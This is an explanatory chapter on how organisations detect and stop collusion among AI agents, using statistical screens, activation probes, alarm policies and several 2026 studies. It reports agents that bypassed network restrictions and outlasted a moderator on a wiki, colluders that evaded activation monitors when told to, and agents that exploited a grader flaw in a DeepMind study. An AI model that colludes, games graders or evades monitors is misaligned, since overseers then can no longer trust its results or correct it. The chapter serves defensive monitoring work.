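Competition authorities face much the same problem as the manager of the service desk. Each member of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high or share out customers, can submit prices that look ordinary on their own. Economists have therefore developed screens, statistics that use prices, bids or sales to flag a group of firms for investigation. A screen can't prove collusion, but it requires only data on outcomes, so an investigator can apply it to agents whose messages reveal nothing.

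### Screens from competition economics

Investigators use a variance screen to find prices that hardly move. They divide the standard deviation of a price by its average. A kettle that sells for $11 on average, with a standard deviation of 66 cents, scores 6%. If the sellers hold the price near $16 and the standard deviation falls to 16 cents, the score is 1%. Competing sellers respond to changes in costs and in rivals' prices, while a cartel tends to leave an agreed price alone, because any change needs a new agreement and may look like cheating.

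Abrantes-Metz, Froeb, Geweke and Taylor (2006), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, examined a scheme to rig bids for frozen fish that the US military bought. When the scheme collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation more than tripled. They then searched for groups of petrol stations with unusually steady prices in Louisville, Kentucky, and found none. Steady prices can have innocent causes, such as steady costs or an owner who lets a pricing agent change prices only once a month. A screen for steady prices can also miss a cartel that passes on every change in costs, or firms that divide a market between them.

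Rotation is another pattern to look for. Suppose four agents bid for twelve delivery contracts and win in the same order three times over. If each agent had an equal chance of winning each contract, regardless of earlier results, a strict rotation like this would occur about once in 700,000 series. American makers of electrical switchgear took turns in the 1950s, using a schedule they called the "phases of the moon" to decide who would submit the lowest bid. However, the case first attracted public attention when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, complained that several firms had sent it identical sealed bids. Honest firms may also take turns, because one that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low for the next.

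A third screen measures how closely firms' prices move together after adjusting for shared costs and demand. Without that adjustment, a rise in the wholesale price of kettles would look like collusion among the sellers. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found a related pattern among share dealers. In 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, competing dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several large companies' shares began using odd eighths almost at once. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

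This record probably overstates how well the screens work, because economists have mostly tested them on cartels that investigators had already exposed. Those tests show how well the screens fit known cases, but not how many markets without collusion they would flag.

### Testing whether two agents favour each other

Agents that approve each other's requests set no prices, but the manager can compare their approvals directly. Suppose a company runs 45 agents that send one another spending requests. Two of them approve 96 of 100 of each other's requests and 80 of 100 comparable requests from other agents. If the sender makes no difference, the best estimate of their approval rate is 176 out of 200, or 88%. The gap between two groups of 100 would then have a standard deviation of

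√(0.88 × 0.12 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.046

The actual gap is 0.16, or about 3.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 2,000 (*p* ≈ 0.0005).

That would be strong evidence if the manager had suspected this pair beforehand. But 45 agents form 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 pairs. If she tests all of them at the usual 5% level, about 50 honest pairs will look suspicious. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00005. The pair's 0.0005 is about ten times too large to meet it.

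With 200 requests in each group and the same approval rates, *z* rises to about 4.9 and *p* falls below one in a million, well below the corrected threshold. She should plan for roughly 200 requests in each group, because that gives a pair with these true rates about a four-in-five chance of crossing the threshold. If the two agents exchange ten requests a week, reaching 200 takes twenty weeks. The original desk of six agents has only 15 pairs, so the threshold is 0.0033 and 100 requests in each group are enough. She can also test only the pairs that have something to gain from each other, as long as she chooses them before looking at the results.

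Each direction needs its own test, because the totals don't show whether both agents favour each other or only one does. The totals of 96 and 80 could come from one agent that approves 49 of 50 requests from anybody, and another that approves 47 of 50 from its partner but 31 of 50 from everyone else.

Larger groups are harder to search. Forty-five agents form 14,190 groups of three and about 35 trillion groups of two or more. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses a shortcut that works when each agent has its own suspicion score. For any group size, the most suspicious group consists of the agents with the highest scores, so a program can sort the agents and compare just 44 groups, one for each size. The shortcut doesn't help with favours, because a favour involves two agents and isn't included in either one's own score.

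### Comparable requests and permutation tests

A difference in case mix can look like favouritism, just as it can look like drift. Suppose the pair approves every well-documented request and 60% of poorly documented ones, whoever sends them. If 90 of the 100 requests they send each other are well documented, they approve 90 + 6 = 96. If 50 of the 100 requests from others are well documented, they approve 50 + 30 = 80. These approval rates are the same as before, even though the pair shows no favouritism.

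A permutation test, which relies on random shuffling like the earlier test for shifts in agents' answers, can take this into account. The manager sorts the requests into groups by kind, amount, quality of evidence and week. A program then shuffles the senders' names within each group thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

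In the example, the approval rates within each group are identical, so the apparent favouritism disappears.

With 2,000 shuffles, the formula can't give a *p* below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, however strong the evidence is. Reaching the corrected threshold for 990 pairs takes about 20,000 shuffles. A more efficient method is to shuffle the whole company's log and record the largest standardised gap among all pairs after each shuffle. A pair in the real log stands out if its gap exceeds 95% of those maximums. This threshold already allows for the number of pairs.

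Shuffling is valid only if the requests in a group are interchangeable. An agent that copies its own recent decisions produces runs of approvals, and a partner whose requests happen to arrive during one of these runs will look favoured. The quality ratings, like the case labels in the drift charts, must also come from a source the two agents can't influence.

### When agents share a model

Even when requests are perfectly matched, two agents may also agree without colluding because they are built on the same language model and judge alike. If the requesting agent leaves out information it considers irrelevant, the reviewing agent may consider it irrelevant too and see the request as complete. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that some models rate their own text more highly than text that people consider equally good. A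 reviewer could therefore favour a copy of itself even if the two have never interacted before.

Suppose 15 of the 45 agents share a model, and all 15 approve one another's requests 96% of the time and everyone else's 80%. With enough data, the pair test would flag 105 pairs. All 105 flags would have one cause, the shared model, so it would be a mistake to treat them as 105 conspiracies. The manager should compare each pair with other pairs on the same model, because a 96% approval rate is unremarkable if it is typical of those pairs.

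She can also replay the same requests to a fresh copy of the reviewer that has no memory of its partner. If the preference remains, it probably comes from the model or its instructions. If it disappears, the agents' shared history is the likelier cause. That would fit the experiments described earlier, in which erasing agents' memory ended their collusion. Hiding the sender's name is a weaker test, since a reviewer running the same model as the sender may recognise its own style. She can also check when the preference appeared, because a built-in one should be present from the first week, while a learned one should grow over time.

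Even if the requester and reviewer aren't colluding, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes that the requester makes. The company is then paying for a second opinion that isn't independent.

### Measuring what the group lost

*Colosseum*, which appeared in February 2026, takes a different approach and compares a group's result with the best result it could have achieved together. Its simulated teams schedule meetings, share out software tasks or manage patient transfers between hospitals. The researchers know how many points each combination of choices earns. If *F*(*x*) is the team's total for the choices *x*, and *x*\* is the best combination, then the loss, which economists call regret, is

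*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

Suppose four agents could have earned 40 points but earned 34. Poor planning might explain the 6-point loss, so it matters which agents bore the loss. The study calculates how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. If two suspected agents could each have gained 1 point and the other two could each have gained 4, the suspects have a "coalition advantage" of 3.

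Monitoring only the team's total loss can miss collusion. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources could serve their own interests while the team's loss stayed at the level of an honest team.

To separate what the agents said from what they did, the researchers also had a language model rate the agents' conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. In their main experiment, they gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models this way, first without encouragement to collude and then with instructions to maximise the pair's joint reward.

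| Change from a team with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Conversation rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

If the private channel made no difference, about half of the 19 models would still show a rise, and a count of 11 or more would occur about one time in three. A count of 15 or more would occur about one time in a hundred. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that instructed agents act on their instructions, but poor evidence that a private channel is enough to make agents collude.

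Suspicious messages were also a poor predictor of actions. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in rating and the change in advantage was slightly negative in both conditions, but not distinguishable from zero in either. Some agents planned in their messages to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which the study calls "collusion on paper". A monitor that only reads messages would flag those agents and miss others that gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious.

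The method assumes the investigator already knows who belongs to the coalition. Most of the teams used a single model throughout, so shared judgement could affect the results. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, which might help them even if it weren't secret. The method uses the best possible outcome as its reference, but nobody at the service desk knows what that is for a month's refunds. The company could instead use a period when agents had no private channel, but then differences in case mix between the periods would matter again.

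### Messages on an abandoned wiki

In the summer of 2026, a large group of AI agents coordinated publicly on a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on this wiki.

The agents were answering timed research questions, usually in series of five. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, and very little time for each later question, so it was valuable to know a later question in advance. The agents' software let them read the internet but not write to it. They got around this by posting through the kind of request that normally just fetches a page.

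The agents began on 24 May by posting lists of useful links. From 16 June, they wrote to one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. On 20 June, an agent posted a way around its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. A volunteer moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". At the peak, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted about 100, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page, which the moderator restored nine times. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses related to OpenAI.

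The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and much of the traffic came through a cloud service that OpenAI uses. But OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own when Gulf News reported the story. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that the company said it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen before publication. OpenAI also said the episode was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

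Von Arx and colleagues use "collude" to mean that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage their developers didn't intend. They aren't sure whether the tasks were for training or testing. If the tasks were tests, the shared answers would have made the agents look more capable than they were, which harms the organisation that relies on the results.

Nobody needs statistics to see that these agents coordinated, because they said so. That makes the wiki useful for checking the statistics.

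### A false positive in the edit history

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analyses the wiki's public data, which contain 14,591 revisions by about 3,100 named agents. Murtuza is the sole author and describes the study's mistakes in unusual detail.

The main test counted pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours by two different agents, then shuffled the agents' names to estimate how many such pairs would arise by chance. The first version discarded every pair by a single agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 pairs it found came from different agents. This made the result (*p* ≈ 0.0005) look like overwhelming evidence of coordination.

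A small example shows why that guarantees a positive result. Suppose agent X edits a page twice and agent Y then edits it once. Of the three pairs of edits, one is X with X and two are X with Y. The faulty program keeps only the two mixed pairs, so the real score is two out of two. When it shuffles the names, Y's edit moves to another position two times out of three. One of the retained pairs then has X on both sides, so the score drops to one out of two. The real score can never be lower than a shuffled one, and with millions of pairs, almost every shuffle scores lower. The *p*-value of 0.0005 is the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

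Murtuza noticed the error because the number of mixed pairs was identical to the total number of pairs. The corrected program builds its list of pairs without using the names, and leaves out rarely active agents and a few very busy pages. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) came from different agents. Shuffling the names produced significantly more mixed pairs. The agents therefore tended to make several edits in a row to their own pages, the opposite of what the first version seemed to show.

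Three other mistakes distorted the early results.

- The program gave each edit only one label and used the first that fitted. A broad label for coordination claimed most edits, so four rarer kinds of behaviour, such as restoring deleted pages, appeared never to occur. A separate search for ordinary words like "message" and "reply" found only 33 edits that seemed to be communication. After reading actual posts, Murtuza added words the agents really used, such as "relay" and "cohort", and found 4,320.
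- Records from different files didn't match. One file called a page "--help" and another called it "dse/--help", so none of 5,217 deletions could be linked to the edits that preceded them. Correcting the names linked 3,969. Removing rarely active agents too early had also hidden many that appeared once, restored a page and left.
- A few busy pages dominated the count. Including just eight of them increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Murtuza first removed these pages from the whole study, which also discarded the front page that the agents and the moderator had fought over. The final version leaves them out only where they would swamp the comparison.

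The count of 4,320 communicating edits is an estimate. Murtuza checked a sample of 132 and found that each contained at least one strongly indicative term, but a post can contain the word "relay" without passing anything on. A better measure of persistence is the 62 edits, made by 53 different agents, that the data link to the specific deletion each one reversed.

The study also found that pages received on average 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, with *p* of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Murtuza interprets this as a sign that deletion discouraged the agents, but the very small *p*-value doesn't show that deletion caused the drop. A moderator deletes pages that someone has recently edited, so the week before would usually be busier even if deletion had no effect.

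The agents coordinated openly, but the corrected test shows the opposite pattern because it measured joint editing, which the agents had little need to do. One agent could post an answer and a hundred others could read it without leaving a trace in the edit history. Meanwhile, every agent that built up a long list of links added more pairs of edits by a single author.

The test also could hardly have detected coordination. If its 606 agents had all been equally active, randomly shuffling their names would have produced mixed pairs about 99.8% of the time. Coordination could barely have raised that figure, while long solo editing sessions could easily have lowered it.

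A statistic needs to match the way the agents would collude. On the wiki, a better one would be how often an answer posted by one agent appeared in another's work sooner than the second agent could have found it alone. Calculating that requires a record of what each agent read and answered, which the public data don't include. At the service desk, if the retention agent colludes with finance by no longer passing on complaints, the two exchange fewer messages, so a screen for unusually frequent contact would miss the collusion.

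### Monitors that read messages or activations

Reading the messages was enough on the wiki, but many colluders in the experiments described earlier wrote nothing incriminating. Some researchers therefore examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They train a probe, a small classifier that learns to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones by their activations.

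*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, first released in April 2026, introduced a set of tests called NARCBench. It trains probes on committees of four agents that choose between two options. In the colluding runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to steer the vote. The probe scores each agent, and a simple rule combines the scores, for example by subtracting the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two.

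The researchers mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best methods reached 1.00 on committees dealing with unfamiliar subjects and at least 0.99 on blackjack games in which one player secretly signalled the card count to another through table talk. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts with some examples to guide it, caught 11 of 20 colluding blackjack runs.

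Results were worse in six less similar settings, including code review and stock manipulation. With one of the models, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. If few groups collude, most of its alerts will be false, as in the earlier service-desk example. The 1% rate is also uncertain, because there were only about 36 honest runs, and one false alarm in 36 is almost 3%.

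*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) raises a more basic objection. In the committee tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instructions rather than the agent's decision.

To test this, the critique adds agents that receive the same instructions plus a note saying they have decided to refuse. A probe trained by the published method couldn't distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46), and a re-created version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A probe trained with refusers included separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model was reading, because it had been relying mainly on the instructions and the note.

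Testing a detector after a committee has voted can also inflate its results. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detects nothing beforehand, when an alarm could still change the outcome. Another rule, which uses only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, distinguishes colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88.

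The activations do seem to contain some information about the decision. The researchers gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices kept an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instructions. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help. In another experiment, they trained the goal of colluding into the model, so no instruction mentioned it. The instruction-reading probe still ranked those agents almost perfectly, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs.

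A probe that recognises instructions could still be useful if an attacker has slipped them into an agent's input where the company can't see them. But it may perform worse once agents know about it. One version caught 87% of attempts normally, 71% when agents knew that a monitor was reading their activations, and 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

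Collusion that nobody asked for is a harder test. Both studies tried their probes on agents that review each other's work under the impossible rule described in the previous section. The best NARCBench method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance. The critique's probe also did no better than chance, but a simple classifier based on the words in the messages reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. Agents in the NARCBench runs, which were a different set of episodes, almost never did, so a company can't assume that its own agents will reveal collusion in their messages.

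Probes also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. The manager of the service desk therefore has only the messages and the history of decisions to work with.

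## What follows an alarm

In the drift example, the manager's chart raised an alarm in week 7. Her twenty agents had made 244 exceptions in seven weeks, and she had expected 196. The total doesn't show why they made more exceptions than expected or what she should change.

### What the alarm counts

She first needs to know exactly what the alarm rule counts and over what period. Her rule counts the exceptions by all twenty agents together each week, and gives a false alarm about once every 13 years. A false alarm rate of "5%" is meaningless unless someone specifies what it is a percentage of.

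*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much a reviewer's workload depends on what she has to do after an alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. If the steps are independent, it raises at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64% of harmless twenty-step tasks. If the reviewer has to open the whole task after any alarm, these per-task rates determine her workload.

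Certifying a rate also requires enough independent cases of the declared unit. If the unit is a task, ten steps from one task count as one case. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most 5% of harmless tasks, a company needs at least 59 harmless tasks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

Even a carefully set threshold may produce too many false alarms or miss unsafe behavior on new cases. Gao tested monitors that read the activations of agents exposed to malicious instructions, and counted ten attempts at the same task as one unit. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. A third monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 units that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had decided in advance to require 40 such units, and so treats this last result as insufficiently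 supported.

### From a total to a cause

The manager should check the data before she suspects the agents. The payment software may have logged credits twice after a failed connection, or investigators may have cleared a backlog and dated old exceptions to the week they found them. She can compare the log with the ledger and date each exception to the week of the original decision. Then she should recalculate the expected number of exceptions from each week's mix of cases, in case a bad batch of packaging explains the rise.

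Suppose 48 extra exceptions remain after both checks. Each of the twenty agents made 490 decisions in the seven weeks and should have made about 10 exceptions. If none of the agents had changed, the highest count among them would still be 16 or more over half the time, so a count of 16 is no reason to suspect an agent. But three agents made 24 each, a total of 72 instead of the expected 29, which accounts for 43 of the 48 extra exceptions. The other seventeen made 172, close to the expected 167.

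According to the log, only these three agents had read in a shared note that three-day delays qualify for a credit. The note may explain the exceptions, but this is still a hypothesis, because anyone who sorts exceptions by agent, case type, hour and model version will probably find some pattern by chance. The manager can test it by running the same cases through copies of the three agents, with and without the note.

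Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a counterfactual test like this to tell a plausible cause from a symptom, and illustrates it with one planning error that led to four visible defects. Jarmak also advises that people make the final judgement about causes.

If the remedy is to remove the note, the manager should remove it, reset the chart's total to zero and keep the 2% baseline. The three agents had been making exceptions in 4.9% of decisions, and confirming a fall to 2% takes about 270 decisions, or nine days of their work. But she picked these agents because their counts were high, and some of that was probably luck, so a small improvement would be likely even if the note hadn't caused any of the exceptions.

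### Responsibility when no entry is to blame

After one bad payment, the log shows which agent made it and which rule it broke. But in this case, about 29 of the 72 exceptions would probably have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. If the alarm had been about discretionary credits, every entry might be defensible, as with pair B earlier. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes more generally that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has.

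Several people may have contributed to the three agents' exceptions. One person approved an unusual credit, another let agents share notes without recording their sources, and a third chose a model that treats such notes as reliable. Jarmak recommends holding people responsible only for what they controlled. By that standard, the person who maintains the shared memory is a better candidate for responsibility than a reviewer who never saw the note.

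Copying and replacing agents makes attribution harder. If the support agent runs as five copies, the log may point to copy 3 while the other four hold the same note. If the company replaced the note's author in May, the new agent may have inherited the note with no record of its source. Retiring the agent with the worst record would leave the cause in place, so the investigator should trace notes, instructions and model versions as well as agents.

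### What ends collusion once it has formed

Agents that have colluded may remember that it worked. In *Sticky Collusion* (October 2026), Cahyono tested what it takes to stop them. The test used the setting described earlier, in which agents review each other's work but can't send the complete logs that the rule requires.

For each of three models, Cahyono let 15 pairs of agents work with the usual reward until both agents had accepted each other's work in two rounds. He saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it several times, changing one condition each time. Because a pair's resumed runs all start from the same history, differences between them are easier to attribute to the changed condition. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted each other's work without the complete log.

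| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
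| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both agents' memory wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward barely reduced collusion. GPT-6-Luna's fall to 56% could be due to chance, since only 8 of its 15 pairs colluded less. The unrewarded pairs showed that agents needed the reward to start colluding, but agents that had already started did not need it to continue.

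The penalty deducted 10 points for each acceptance without the complete log. Using the averages worked out earlier, such an acceptance now earned 9 − 10 = −1 point, while rejecting still earned 1. Following the rule was now better by only 2 points, and the agents had just four rounds to notice. An audit message that named the violation worked much better than the penalty on GPT-6-Luna, but not on the other two models. Penalties were far more effective in the Cournot market described earlier, but the firms there could read the rules from the start. Penalties may be better at preventing collusion than at ending it, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

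Replacing one agent stopped joint acceptance of unverified work when the reward had also stopped, because the newcomer always rejected it. The remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept it too. Within five rounds, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, while pairs of new agents colluded in 2, 15 and 4 of 15 runs respectively. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

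Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every pair. Partial wipes were unreliable. Deleting past messages between the agents ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the recorded reasons for past verdicts cut the rate to 26% for GPT-6-Luna but hardly changed it for the others.

The most promising intervention was repairing the channel. Cahyono told the agents they could now send complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work. The former colluders accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about as often as agents whose memories had been wiped.

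These results, like Ma and colleagues' software repairs, support fixing the cause first. At the service desk, the company could stop marking the finance agent down for complaints and send it every complaint directly. If the agents still favour each other, the company should save a copy of both memories as evidence and then wipe them. Wiping them while the old scoring remains only restarts the process, as the row for two replaced agents shows. The company should plant faulty requests to measure the result.

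Asking the agents may also help. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, colluders accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, none falsely claimed it had, even though their partner lost points when they told the truth.

Cahyono's main results cover one kind of task and only pairs that began colluding within ten rounds. His agents also kept their whole history, whereas many deployed agents keep summaries. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs searching databases, collusion fell to 1 of 25 rounds when the agents learned that the reward had stopped. Collusion may be easier to end in some settings than the table suggests.

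### Reducing autonomy automatically

An investigation takes days, and the agents may keep making decisions in the meantime. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, October 2026), a proposal for hospital agents that arrange care, suggests restricting the agents as soon as the monitor detects trouble.

In this design, an agent proposes an action, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home, and separate software checks it against fixed rules. Each type of task has one of three levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent only drafts, at level 1 a person must approve each action, and at level 2 the agent may complete certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. A "circuit breaker" lowers the level when results get worse and passes the remaining work to people.

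One monitor checks for drift, alert fatigue and abnormal agreement together. It uses a cumulative-sum chart to detect slow changes, tracks how often people override its alerts, and compares how often the checking software approves the agent's proposals with a baseline from a trial period. If the software begins to approve everything and nobody has recently changed the rules, the monitor raises an alarm, because the agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly. High agreement isn't suspicious by itself, since a good agent should need few corrections.

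Wu and colleagues have built parts of this system but haven't tested it in live care. They calculated the monitor's measures only on past examples and haven't triggered the automatic downgrades under live conditions. In laboratory tests, the checking software caught 91.1% of 1,000 deliberately damaged proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real hospital records. The circuit breaker acted in less than a thousandth of a second. These tests show that the circuit breaker works, but not that the monitor would trigger it at the right time. Wu and colleagues plan a randomised trial at Duke Health.

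The design also starts a new baseline whenever the hospital changes the agent's model, so the chart would treat a more lenient model as normal. Wu and colleagues require a test on stored cases before each change, however, and that test might reveal the leniency.

An automatic downgrade can also overload the people who take over. If the manager had to approve all 1,400 of her desk's weekly decisions, she would get 280 requests a day. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would stop only about 40% of the harmful ones. It would be safer to downgrade only the kind of case that caused the alarm, or to pause those payments until someone can review them. Jarmak also recommends restoring autonomy one type of action at a time.

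### Complaints that nobody read in time

Agents may notice a problem before it shows on any chart. In a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, some agents used a feedback channel, which they believed reached the organisers, to report cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that nobody monitored the channel during the run and that the researchers read it afterwards. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, also report that nobody monitored it in real time.

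The researchers had given 100 agents 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. An automatic grader checked each proof, and the system put accepted proofs in a shared library. Once one agent's proof was accepted, the problem closed to all the others. After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems properly. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and others learned to exploit it from the library and messages. Within another 27 minutes, the remaining 34 problems were closed.

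| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---:|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Objected or reported it | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Agents in the second group saw others cheat without consequences while the supply of problems shrank. One concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. The agents that objected could warn others and propose fixes, but Kumari notes that they couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block a cheat.

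Someone reading the complaints would have had less than half an hour to pause the grader. A simple chart of the agents' solving speed might have helped, because that speed suddenly almost doubled. The study didn't test either remedy. The Indian Express reports that the researchers recommend monitored communication channels and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

A company shouldn't act on agents' complaints without checking them, since colluding agents could use false complaints to get an honest one removed. In this case checking would have been easy, because anyone could have submitted a false proof and seen the grader accept it.

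### When one failure hides another

Suppose the finance and retention agents were already colluding when the company recorded its baseline, and finance was approving 90% of retention's large requests. The chart's normal rate would then be 90%. If the company later fixed the scoring and the rate fell to 50%, the repair would trigger an alarm. Comparing retention's requests with similar ones from billing would avoid this problem because both sets come from the same period.

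Fatigue can hide drift in a similar way. Suppose the people who judge exceptions find all of them in January but only 60% in June. If the true rate rises from 2% to 3%, the recorded rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, and the desk appears to have improved. The company should therefore test the judges with planted cases before relying on a chart of their findings.

More monitoring can then make fatigue worse. If the company with 45 agents tested every pair for favouritism each month without correcting the threshold, it would add about 50 false alerts a month. If the manager starts clearing those unread as well, she may approve exceptions that other agents later copy, causing more drift. A single limit on false alerts across all monitors would help prevent this, because any new monitor would have to fit within it.

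### Monitors drift too

Many monitors are language models, so a supplier's update can change what they flag. New kinds of cases can also make an unchanged monitor less accurate. If a monitor used to flag 2% of decisions and now flags 1%, the agents may have improved or the monitor may be missing more problems.

Running the monitor every month on a fixed set of harmful and harmless cases helps distinguish these explanations, because the agents can't affect the result. Wu and colleagues propose a similar test before any change to the checking rules. Their software would replay stored cases and list those the new rules newly block and those they newly allow. The second list is especially important because a missed case produces no alert.

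A fixed set can't include kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, so people also need to review a random sample of the decisions that the monitor didn't flag. This takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If reviewers find no harm in 300 of these decisions, they can be 95% confident that the monitor is missing harm in less than about 1% of them. At a desk with 9,800 unflagged decisions a day, that could still mean almost 98 harmful decisions daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews that find no harm, or a month at 100 a day. Reviewing a larger share of the most consequential decisions would make better use of that time.

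Adversarial agents can also mislead monitors that adjust to recent conditions, as Helm and colleagues found in May 2026. A company can run such a monitor alongside one with a fixed baseline and require a named person to approve every new baseline, with the date and reason logged.
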